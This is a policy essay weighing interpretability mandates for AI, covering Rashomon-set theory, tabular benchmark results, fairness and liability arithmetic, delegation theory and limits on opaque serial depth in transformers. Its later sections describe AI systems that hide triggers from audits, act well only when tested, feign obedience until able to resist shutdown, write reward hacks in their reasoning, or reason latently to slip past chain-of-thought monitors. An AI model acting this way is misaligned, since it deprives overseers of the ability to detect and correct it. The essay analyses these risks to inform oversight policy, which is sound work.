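The COMPAS result is weaker evidence against complex models than it first appears, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The test therefore compares a simple public model with a secret one, and a law requiring publication would fix the secrecy without limiting how complex models can be. To support her broader claim, Rudin needs comparisons with the best complex models and some reason to expect the result to hold for untested tasks.

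### Why a simple model is likely to exist

The reason she offers is that most tables admit many good models. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes, contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best:

error of f ≤ error of the best model + θ.

If the best model is wrong in 30 per cent of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 31 per cent. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) similarly defines the trade-off as the situation in which none of the accurate models is interpretable.

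Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain why a large set probably contains a simple model. They first argue by counting. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 possible models are in the set, and that 526 simple models are scattered at random among the 100,000. The chance that none of the 526 is in the set is about 0.99 to the power 526, or half a per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of the models are in the set, there must be 5,156 simple models for the chance to be that low.

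Simple models are not really a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also argue from how close simple models can be to complex ones. A staircase with enough steps stays close to a smooth curve, and some simple model may likewise make nearly the same predictions as any given complex one. If small changes in predictions cause only small changes in error, a simple model close enough to a very good complex one will also be good. A larger Rashomon set has room for more neighbourhoods of similar models, each with its own simple model. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of the conditions are hard to verify on real data. As an easier indication, they suggest running several standard algorithms and seeing whether all do about equally well. If they do, the set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

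The set of models nearly as good as the best tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records turn out differently. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain why in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and chance then reverses one outcome in five. Its error rate rises to 26 per cent, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes performance on past cases a worse guide to new ones. In this example, the term in the paper's bound that depends on the variance grows by at least 46 per cent. An analyst who tests a complex model on fresh data sees it do badly and switches to a simpler type. Among the simpler models, a larger fraction are nearly as good as the best. The researchers proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it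 on 19 datasets. These good models may include an even simpler one.

Noise also narrows the differences in accuracy between models. A model that was wrong in 15 per cent of cases before the reversals is wrong in 29 per cent afterwards, so the gap between it and the best model falls from five percentage points to three. More models therefore come within a fixed margin of the best.

But how noisy an outcome is depends on what the table records. An arrest that looks random given someone's age and criminal record may be more predictable from a probation officer's notes. The theory compares only models that use the same columns, so a complex system might still do better by using information a simple model can't take in.

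### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. That includes additive models, which fit a separate curve for each variable and add the results. She thinks earlier statisticians saw a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy because their simple models were straight lines and decision trees built by a 1984 method. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

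A study of a large health survey supports her view. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used ten types of model to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model with some terms for pairs of variables. TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions from a new one without further training.

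| Model | Readable | 39 variables | 37 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.891 | 0.841 | 0.819 |
| Explainable boosting machine | yes | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.823 |
| CatBoost (many trees combined) | no | 0.893 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| TabICL | no | 0.893 | 0.844 | 0.822 |

The explainable boosting machine scored within 0.005 of every other model, the margin the researchers chose. Removing two variables that mostly reflect an existing heart diagnosis lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst remaining models. The choice of variables mattered far more than the choice of model, as Rudin would expect for a noisy outcome.

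Other results are less favourable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, scoring them from 0 to 1. On one, logistic regression got 0.36, a decision tree 0.93 and XGBoost, which combines many trees, 0.97. On another, the tree got 0.45 and XGBoost 0.64. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models are competitive on tabular data in general but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on how several variables combine.

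The choice among readable models also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, it found no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. A mandate that approved only one type of model would therefore lose more accuracy than one that let developers choose among readable types.

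Some newer designs avoid most of the accuracy loss by being only partly interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a system that predicts from a weighted average of known cases, using weights that an inspector can see. Across 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of an opaque version's and about half a point below that of the best related system. But a neural network still determines which cases count as similar, so the design would probably fail a strict interpretability mandate.

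Complex models for tabular data are also improving. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets by how often each beats the others, with a default random forest (a large collection of trees) fixed at 1,000 points. TabICL had 1,388 points in 2025. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report 1,676 for their own system, which placed only eleventh. On the usual scale for such ratings, a score of 1,676 means beating the random forest about 98 per cent of the time. The ratings do not measure the size of those wins, and many could be too small to matter to a bank or a hospital. Still, a readable model that matched the best complex ones two years ago may not match them now.

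### If interpretability is free, why require it?

If the simple model loses almost no accuracy, the mandate has little downside. In Theorem 1, the part of the regulator's target that a readable model leaves out is then close to zero, so even a slight misalignment that escapes the audit is enough to justify the rule. A small loss can still add up, since half a percentage point of accuracy is 5,000 extra mistakes in a million decisions.

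Rudin argues that companies don't adopt readable models unprompted because, although society gives up little by using them, the seller loses profits. A company that charges for each prediction can't make money from three rules that anyone can copy. And if a mistake in an overcomplicated score keeps a prisoner in jail years too long, the company that sold the score loses nothing. Readable models also take more computing and more expert time to build, and many organisations have nobody trained to build them. In delegation terms, the developer's bias towards complexity comes largely from the profits of secrecy, and a regulator has little reason to accommodate it.

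Rudin proposes a milder rule than a full-transparency mandate. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would forbid a black box only when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. Her weaker alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would allow a complex model that performs better, so neither has the main drawback that Blattner and colleagues attribute to complexity limits.

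Somebody has to look for the simple model, and a company that profits from secrecy has no reason to look hard. A half-hearted search will make the black box seem necessary. Rudin expects fear of criticism to keep companies honest under the reporting rule, which seems optimistic unless outsiders can get the data and look for a simple model themselves. She also accepts that the stricter rule could drive companies out of useful work if applied too broadly, and suggests paying the creators of readable models a lump sum.

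### Objections from fairness and from learning theory

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that simplicity can reduce fairness as well as accuracy, although people often defend simple rules as fairer because anyone can inspect them. In the paper's model, a simple rule sorts applicants by a few features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a category the category's average score. Two applicants with the same features are equally good whichever group they belong to, but better features are rarer in the disadvantaged group. For any simple rule that lumps together people of different merit, there is a more complex rule that does at least as well on both the quality of the applicants selected and the number selected from the disadvantaged group, however many places there are, and does strictly better for some number of places.

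The paper's example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged applicants apply for 100 places. Sixty of the advantaged applicants and 30 of the disadvantaged ones have strong essays. Applicants with strong essays have a merit of 0.8, and the rest have a merit of 0.4.

| Admission rule | Average merit of those admitted | Share from the disadvantaged group |
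|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 0.58 | 50% |
| Ignore essays, rank by group | 0.64 | 0% |
| Read only disadvantaged applicants' essays | 0.62 | 59% |
| Read all essays | 0.76 | 36% |

Reading only the disadvantaged applicants' essays beats ignoring essays on both measures, as the theorem implies. The second row illustrates another of the paper's results. When the college ignores essays, group membership becomes a clue to the essays' quality. This gives a college that cares only about merit a reason to discriminate, which it would not have if it read every essay.

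The last row shows that the theorem gives little support to a developer who wants freedom to build complex models. A college that cared only about merit would read all the essays and admit fewer disadvantaged applicants than if it read none. The theorem guarantees that a better complex rule exists, but a developer might not choose it. The better rule may also have to treat the two groups differently, which the law forbids in some settings. The theorem sets no minimum on the improvement, which could be tiny where a simple model is already about as accurate as any other. It also covers only rules that average people within categories, which excludes additive models that use all the variables.

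In the heart study, the readable model, an explainable boosting machine, was no fairer than XGBoost. With a single cut-off for everyone, the share of heart attacks detected was 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men with the readable model, and 12.7 points lower with XGBoost. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the gap to about one point by editing the readable model's curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex. Using separate cut-offs for men and women with XGBoost worked as well. The readable model did help them see why a four-point gap remained after they deleted sex from it, because its terms showed that sex was acting through age, general health and smoking.

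Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give a more general account of when a readability requirement reduces accuracy. They treat the requirement as a restriction on the set of models a learning algorithm can choose from, and split the chosen model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, which a restriction can raise or leave unchanged. Estimation error is the extra error from having too little data to find that best model, and a restriction often reduces it.

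Suppose the best possible complex model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the best possible simple one in 21 per cent. With a small dataset, estimation error might add four percentage points to the complex model's error rate and one to the simple model's, so the simple model would be more accurate, with an error rate of 22 per cent against 24. With a hundred times as much data, estimation error would typically fall to about a tenth, and the complex model would be more accurate, with an error rate of 20.4 per cent against 21.1. Requiring a readable model can therefore raise accuracy, lower it or make no difference, and favourable results on small datasets are a poor guide to how much accuracy a company with a vast dataset would lose. The heart study is reassuring because its readable model lost almost no accuracy even with hundreds of thousands of respondents.

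Restrictions can also make learning slower. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a short logical formula that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can learn, although one can learn a longer, less readable equivalent. Rudin accepts that finding the best readable model is hard in theory and often difficult in practice, but replies that better algorithms can now solve some of these problems. CORELS found its best rule list for the Florida arrest records in under a minute.

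### Beyond tables

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables of named variables with a single outcome to predict. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) reports that before 2025, all methods for computing Rashomon sets dealt with yes-or-no predictions from tables. The paper extends these methods to images, but not to language or computer code.

The theory gives less reason to expect a simple model in vision and language. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little of the noise that leads analysts to choose simpler models and makes different models perform similarly. Rudin treats both fields as low-noise problems and acknowledges that enormously complex neural networks dominate them. A single pixel or word also means little, unlike a person's age or number of prior arrests, so a short formula has no useful inputs to add up. Her case for readable models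 is therefore strong for credit scores and court risk scores, but it gives regulators almost no reason to expect a readable replacement for a system that writes contracts or software.

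## The view that severe hidden risks justify the sacrifice

A strict limit on complexity would mean giving up a lot in language and software, where no interpretable system can replace the best ones. Some people would accept that loss because they think a very capable system might pursue a goal nobody chose, that inspectors might not find out in time, and that the damage could exceed the system's entire value.

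Theorem 1 is compatible with this argument, since it implies that a simple rule is better when the misalignment is harder to describe than the regulator's ideal. Blattner and colleagues treat that case as the exception, but it may be the normal case for a system with a hidden aim.

### When an audit has nothing to aim at

Suppose a system does what the regulator wants unless ten particular yes-or-no facts about its situation are all true, in which case it does something the regulator would never allow. If each fact is true half the time, independently of the others, this happens in one case in 1,024. The regulator audits the system by fitting a weighted sum of variables to its output, as in Blattner and colleagues' model. Even if the regulator chooses exactly those ten variables, the weighted sum accounts for only 10/1,023 of the variation in the misbehaviour, or about 1 per cent, because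 the misbehaviour depends on all ten facts at once and any one of them is little help in predicting it. Testing the exact combination would expose the problem, but the regulator would have to know which one to test, and there are 1,024 combinations of ten facts and more than a million of twenty.

Broader testing may not help either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests are informative only if the test cases resemble the cases that come up in use. A system that could tell tests from real use might behave well only in tests. Someone could also plant a trigger for bad behavior and use cryptography to hide it from anyone who doesn't know it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system with its own aims, but too weak to prevent a shutdown, would do best to appear obedient until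 it was stronger. Passing an audit would be weak evidence that such a system was safe.

Rare disasters barely change average squared error, so by Theorem 1 it would still be better to allow such a system unless a simple one performed almost as well. The argument for the mandate therefore depends on a measure of harm in which one disaster can outweigh thousands of ordinary successes.

### The expected-value test

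Let V be the value that a mandate gives up and D the damage from a catastrophe. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe that audits fail to prevent if complex designs are legal, and q the probability under the mandate. The mandate pays when

(p − q) × D > V.

If the mandate costs 20 and a catastrophe would cost 10,000, the mandate is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. A mandate that halves the risk is therefore worthwhile only if the risk starts above 0.4 per cent.

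| Share of the risk that the mandate removes | Starting risk above which it pays |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% |

The starting risk is what remains after audits, so better audits weaken the case for requiring interpretable designs. Suppose complex systems carry a risk of 1 per cent if nobody inspects them. Halving that risk is worth 50, which exceeds the cost of 20. But if audits already catch four-fifths of the dangerous systems, the remaining risk is 0.2 per cent, and halving it is worth only 10, which is less than the cost.

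Whether a mandate is justified depends as much on the value it gives up as on the risk it removes. A figure of 20 might suit a mandate for a few dangerous uses, but a strict mandate at the frontier would give up most of the value of general-purpose AI. If that value is 1,000 on the same scale, the mandate has to lower the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points to make up for the loss. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10 per cent. For someone whose estimate was exactly 10 per cent, a frontier mandate would have to remove all of the risk to make up for the lost value. The surveys also report opinions about systems far beyond human ability, so they are a poor guide to the risk from any particular product.

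Critics object that a large enough damage figure can justify anything. If D is 10 billion and V is 20, reducing the probability of catastrophe by two in a billion is enough to justify the mandate, and nobody can measure a change that small. The objection is sound against any argument that relies on the size of the damage alone. A large D magnifies an increase in risk as much as a decrease, so by the same arithmetic the mandate is unjustified if it might raise the probability by three in a billion. When the stakes are this high, the case for the mandate depends almost entirely on whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely. A regulator would be wise to act only on differences in probability large enough for some evidence to bear on them.

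Bengio and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to risks of extreme severity and unknown likelihood. They note that scientists have applied it to geoengineering and to research that makes viruses more dangerous. The principle is a good reason to study a risk before taking it. It is less useful for choosing between two policies that both carry unknown risks, and a mandate may carry such risks too.

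A mandate could fail to lower the risk if, for example, development moves abroad. Suppose the total risk is 1 per cent, with 0.6 points from developers the regulator controls and 0.4 from developers abroad. The mandate halves the domestic part, but customers and engineers go elsewhere and the foreign part grows. With V at 20 and D at 10,000, the mandate is worthwhile if the foreign part grows by less than 0.1 points. If it grows by more than 0.3 points, the mandate increases the total risk and also makes the world poorer.

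Forgoing benefits can also lead to deaths, and V should include those lives. If the units are thousands of deaths, the example compares 20,000 people who die for lack of treatments with a catastrophe that kills ten million. The comparison also depends on how long the mandate lasts. If the mandate causes a loss of 20 every year and averts a catastrophe that could happen only once, the loss over five years is 100, and the required reduction in probability increases to one percentage point.

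### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Regulators can repeal a mandate but may be unable to undo a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues say a loss of human control could be irreversible, because a system that avoided shutdown could copy itself to other computers and act to stop people from disabling it. This difference in reversibility can justify waiting even when a system passes the expected-value test.

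Suppose a complex system would bring benefits of 100 but has a 0.5 per cent chance of a hidden aim that would cause damage of 10,000. The expected damage is 50, so building it now is worth 50 on balance. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefits to 80 but give inspectors tools that catch 80 per cent of dangerous aims. The remaining risk would be 0.1 per cent and the expected damage 10, so the project would be worth 70. Waiting is therefore better than building now, even though building now is better than never building. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value".

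In this example, waiting a year is worthwhile if the new tools catch more than 40 per cent of dangerous aims. If the tools take two years to arrive, they have to catch more than 80 per cent. So the argument supports a temporary rule with a review date, and it weakens with each year that the tools don't arrive. Delay also does irreversible harm, since a late treatment can't help people who have already died. And researchers learn to interpret complex systems largely by studying them, so a mandate that covered research as well as commercial use could delay the new tools.

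### Liability and competition

If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to choose safe designs even without a rule. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) argues that parties who could cause more harm than their assets would cover engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care, because they don't face the full cost. His model is about individuals, but he expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms.

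If a developer has assets of 500 and its system has a 0.4 per cent chance of doing damage of 10,000, the expected harm is 40. The developer can lose at most 500, so it expects to pay only 2. If the system earns 20, the developer will build it, even though society loses 20 on average. The developer will also refuse to spend 5 on a precaution that halves the risk, because the precaution would save it only 1, even though it would save society 20.

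Insurance only partly solves the problem. Shavell's earlier paper, *The judgment proof problem* (1986), describes someone considering $100,000 of cover who would escape $70,000 of that liability if he were uninsured. Seven-tenths of his premium would cover liability he would not otherwise pay, so he may sensibly buy less cover or none. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. But Shavell found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and otherwise weakens the incentive to take care. Minimum asset requirements can shut out small firms whose activities would have been worthwhile.

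An insurer that can't tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one can't reward a careful developer with a lower premium. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, propose that insurers use evidence about a model's inner workings to assess its risk. That use is a reason to value interpretable designs even for harms well short of catastrophe. The shortfall in liability justifies setting some rule in advance, but the rule need not be about design, since a licence or a security requirement might reduce the risk at lower cost.

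Competition makes developers less willing to pay for readability. Suppose two developers both sell readable systems, and either could take customers worth 15 from the other by switching to an opaque one. Each opaque system adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe costing 10,000, an expected harm of 20, of which its developer expects to pay 1. Each developer gains by switching whatever the other does. Once both have switched, they have the same customers as before and the public faces an expected harm of 40. A rule that bound both of them would cost neither any customers. (If the opaque systems are better for customers as well, that benefit belongs in V.)

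Bengio and colleagues see the same pattern among companies and among countries seeking military advantage, and conclude that only global coordination can solve it, a condition that would be hard for a national mandate to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues instead favour methods whose cost falls as developers reuse them, because they worry that any safety measure with a high "safety tax" tempts developers to cut corners.

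### Agents whose bias nobody knows

Economists have studied how a principal should deal with an agent whose goals she does not know. When the agent makes many decisions, the principal's best policy is often less strict than a ban.

*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2014) looks for the rule that does best against the worst kind of agent the principal might face. In one example, a school does not know whether a teacher is lenient or harsh. The school can fix the class average and let the teacher decide who gets which grade. A lenient teacher who raises one student's grade must then lower another's, so leniency no longer affects the grades.

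The same idea works in the delegation example from the first section. Suppose a developer builds N designs, and the regulator fixes their total complexity at N/2 and leaves the rest to the developer. Its best choice for each design is

y = θ + (1/2 − the average of θ across all its designs).

The regulator's average loss per design is 1/(12N), or about 0.0008 for 100 designs, regardless of the developer's bias b. Under the best ceiling on a single design, the loss is 0.0087 even when b is only 0.1.

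This works because the bias is the same for every decision. A teacher who liked giving extreme grades could satisfy a fixed average with a mixture of As and Ds. The school could instead fix the number of each grade and ask the teacher to rank the students. Frankel shows that this is the best rule against any teacher who at least prefers to give better students higher grades. Zhou (2025) gives more general conditions under which a principal should base her rule only on what she knows and ignore the agent's unknown preferences. One application is a decision with several dimensions, where the principal doesn't know how the agent trades them off.

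A regulator could use a quota of this kind to counter a developer's preference for complex designs. But the quota would do nothing about a hidden aim in a design it allows, and a single system may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The theory supports a strict rule more strongly when there is only one decision and the possible bias is large. The randomised rule that He and colleagues recommend requires the regulator to know only an upper limit on the bias, even if the bias varies with the circumstances. But if that limit is 0.8, the rule's worst-case loss is 0.239, only slightly below the 0.25 of a single fixed design. A regulator that judges rules by their worst case and can't rule out a very large bias therefore gains almost nothing by allowing discretion. However, the fixed design in this result is the one halfway along the scale, not the simplest one.

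Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply the question to AI systems, so in their model the system is the agent. They ask when a person should hand decisions to a system whose beliefs and values she is unsure about. Handing over every possible decision makes sense only under a very strong condition. If she learned exactly what the system believed and valued, she would have to find that it shared every strict preference she then had between two options. A single disagreement is enough to break the condition, because some possible decision will turn on it. (The theorem assumes a sufficiently rich range of options.)

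Handing over one type of decision requires far less agreement. People use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay because good advice is worth more than the fees. Herrmann and colleagues show that a misaligned system can likewise be worth using if it is accurate enough or can do things its user cannot. But extra abilities also change which problems come up, so a system that handles familiar problems well may still be a bad choice if its abilities lead to more dangerous ones, such as automated negotiations with very high stakes.

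This argument supports strict rules for systems that can act across many settings with few limits, and looser rules for systems that do one job. A mandate covering every complex design would treat software that reads X-rays the same as a system with access to a company's servers and bank accounts, even though the same neural network might be acceptable in the first role and far too risky in the second.

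### What the safe-by-design proposals ask for

The best-known proposals for AI that is safe by design are also motivated by the worry about hidden aims, but none of them would require full transparency.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to show that their systems are safe once those systems pass some threshold of risk or capability, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They propose doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For a machine that makes DNA, the world model would cover how sequences relate to disease, the specification would exclude sequences useful for making pathogens,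 and the verifier would check the risk of each sequence.

The AI system can remain unreadable as long as the verifier can check what it does. People need to understand the world model, but that may be much easier than understanding the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million and 10,000 steps, that is 99 per cent. Guaranteeing a failure rate below the 0.2 per cent in the earlier example would require an error rate of about one in five million. That might be possible for a machine with a narrow job, but it is hard to imagine for a model of how millions of users will respond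 to advice. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both readable and accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case, which could rule out many useful actions. They also hope that AI will do much of the proof-writing. That would make verification easier, but people would still have to agree on what counts as harm.

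Bengio and colleagues would restrict an AI's goals instead of its complexity. They argue that a system is dangerous in the way they fear only if it has intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and almost no ability to act. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The theories would be statements about cause and effect in ordinary or formal language, and a user could ask for the justification of each step. But a neural network would calculate the probabilities, so a regulator could not read the whole system and a strict mandate would ban it.

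The proposal matters to the expected-value test because it could reduce the value given up. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to speed up research in medicine and other sciences, and to block another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. If it preserved three-quarters of a total value of 1,000, the sacrifice would be 250, and the probability of catastrophe would have to fall by 2.5 percentage points instead of ten to justify it. The system is still a research plan, and its designers acknowledge a weakness. A user could repeatedly ask what someone with a certain goal would do next, carry out each answer and report the results, which would turn the system into the kind of goal-seeking system it was meant to replace. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for legal and security controls.

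Sengupta and colleagues ask developers to design complex models for inspection from the start. They want separate modules that inspectors can examine one at a time, fewer internal units that mix unrelated ideas, and permanent records of the model's internal states. They concede that these features trade off against raw capacity, and that full transparency may be neither feasible nor desirable. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny. A design rule that produced such accounts would make regulators more confident without making a catastrophe less likely.

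## The view that only designs which hide reasoning should be limited

A regulator could let developers build models of any size and complexity, and restrict only designs that let a model reason at length in its internal numbers without writing the reasoning down. Today's leading language models work through hard problems in a readable chain of thought, and supporters of this middle position want to keep it that way.

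This rule avoids the worst problem with each alternative. A strict mandate at the frontier gives up most of the value of general-purpose AI, whereas this rule gives up only what latent reasoning would add. A targeted audit needs someone to say beforehand where the misalignment lies, but a person reading a model's reasoning can spot a plan to cheat without having predicted it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models caught exploiting flaws in their training or manipulating data have often said so in their reasoning, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". Written reasoning also helps investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford noted that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together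 what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

### Why a transformer has to write things down

Nearly all frontier systems are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The numbers representing each token pass up through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the model can also use what it has already computed for earlier tokens, so information moves up the stack and forward to later tokens, but never down through the layers. At the top, the model chooses a token, which enters at the bottom when the model computes the next one. A result from the top can return to the bottom only through that token.

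A chain of reasoning with more steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the text. This applies only to serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding 1,000 numbers is not serial, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Some planning problems seem to be different, because under widely believed conjectures in computer science, no amount of parallel work makes them short.

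Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy task because it learned to, and it could lose the habit, but on a hard enough task it has to write the reasoning out. The argument for limiting designs depends on this necessity and on the hope that the most serious harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, take long planning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many severe risks but call it an open question, and they expect some dangerous acts to need little reasoning.

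Recurrence is another way to send results from the top of the model's stack of layers back to the bottom. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it chooses a token. A continuous latent chain of thought goes further, feeding the numbers at the top of the stack straight back in at the bottom, round after round, without choosing a token at all. Developers have good reasons to want this, since choosing a single word discards most of what the model has computed, and looping can get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

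Having to reason in text guarantees only that some of a model's reasoning appears there. People can usually follow it because models learn to write by imitating people, but heavy training on whether the final answer is right could make it harder to follow. No rule about architecture can settle whether the text accurately describes the computation.

### Opaque serial depth

A rule needs a way to tell a design that hides reasoning from one that doesn't. Counting layers won't do, because engineers can divide the same computation into layers in different ways. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure from the theory of computation. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An inspector marks the points in the circuit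 that people can read. Opaque serial depth is then

max over u of [ min over C of (longest path in C) ],

where u is a readable point and C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes u from the readable points before it. The limit on size rules out a giant table listing the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but absurd. Nobody can feasibly find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound.

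The researchers illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies the function again, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies, then adds four products in two rounds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

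They did the same for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google publishes, and counted only the input and output tokens as readable. In the smallest model, 22 layers use only a short stretch of the preceding text and have a depth of 169 each, while four layers use all of it and have a depth of 181 each. Reading in a token and choosing the next one adds 48, for a total of 4,490.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Upper bound for a text of T tokens | At maximum length |
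|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂T | 11,662 |

Depth grows far more slowly than size and hardly depends on the length of the text. Doubling the length adds 8 to the depth of the smallest model.

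Other designs give very different results. If the smallest Gemma model ran its whole stack twice for each token, its depth would be about 8,900. If it reasoned for 1,000 rounds in a continuous latent chain that nobody could read, its depth would be around 4.5 million. In recurrent networks that pass hidden numbers from each token to the next, depth grows in proportion to the text's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model can also store unreadable numbers between conversations and build on them later, the number of layers, the length of the text and the width of the network no longer limit its depth.

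The measure is also easy to use, because the researchers published a program that calculates a bound in seconds from the architecture alone, without a trained model. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent above those calculated by hand. They also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. That model had 91 billion parameters, with 11 billion active at a time. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for it, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth than ordinary ones. If so, developers could make models much larger without making them more opaque in this sense.

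I would not lean hard on that comparison.

The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which explains much of the gap. Later figures from the same program show the opposite order. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has a bound of 21,235, while the larger Gemma 4 31B has one of 13,750. These are all upper bounds, so the true order could differ.

### A ceiling on depth

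A limit on opaque serial depth would work like the cap in delegation theory, leaving the developer full discretion over model size, training data and everything else. It would correct the developer's bias toward latent reasoning, which saves the developer money but puts much of the risk from unreadable plans on other people.

Upper bounds suit this kind of rule because a developer can show that its model complies by producing any circuit for it that is shallower than the ceiling. The regulator doesn't have to find the circuit itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that contrived circuits other than giant tables may also make a model look shallower than it is, and they suggest that experts decide which circuits are reasonable.

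The level of the ceiling is harder to choose, since the depth of existing models does not show which limit would serve the public best. Developers can add loops one at a time, so there is no natural gap at which to draw the line, even though ordinary transformers have depths in the thousands or low tens of thousands and a long latent chain has a depth in the millions.

A ceiling would also fail to address some worries about hidden aims. For example, a system might misbehave only when ten particular facts are all true. A circuit can check ten facts in four rounds, so any transformer could recognise the trigger without writing anything. The ceiling would help only if the misbehaviour itself took long planning.

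The amount of hidden reasoning a model can do may also increase while its depth stays fixed. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all frontier developers to publish their own figures. A better-trained model can do more with the same number of steps, so a depth limit that makes models write out most of their dangerous planning today may make them write out less of it in a few years.

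### What counts as readable

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) shows how heavily a model's depth depends on which points the inspector marks as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it is considering.

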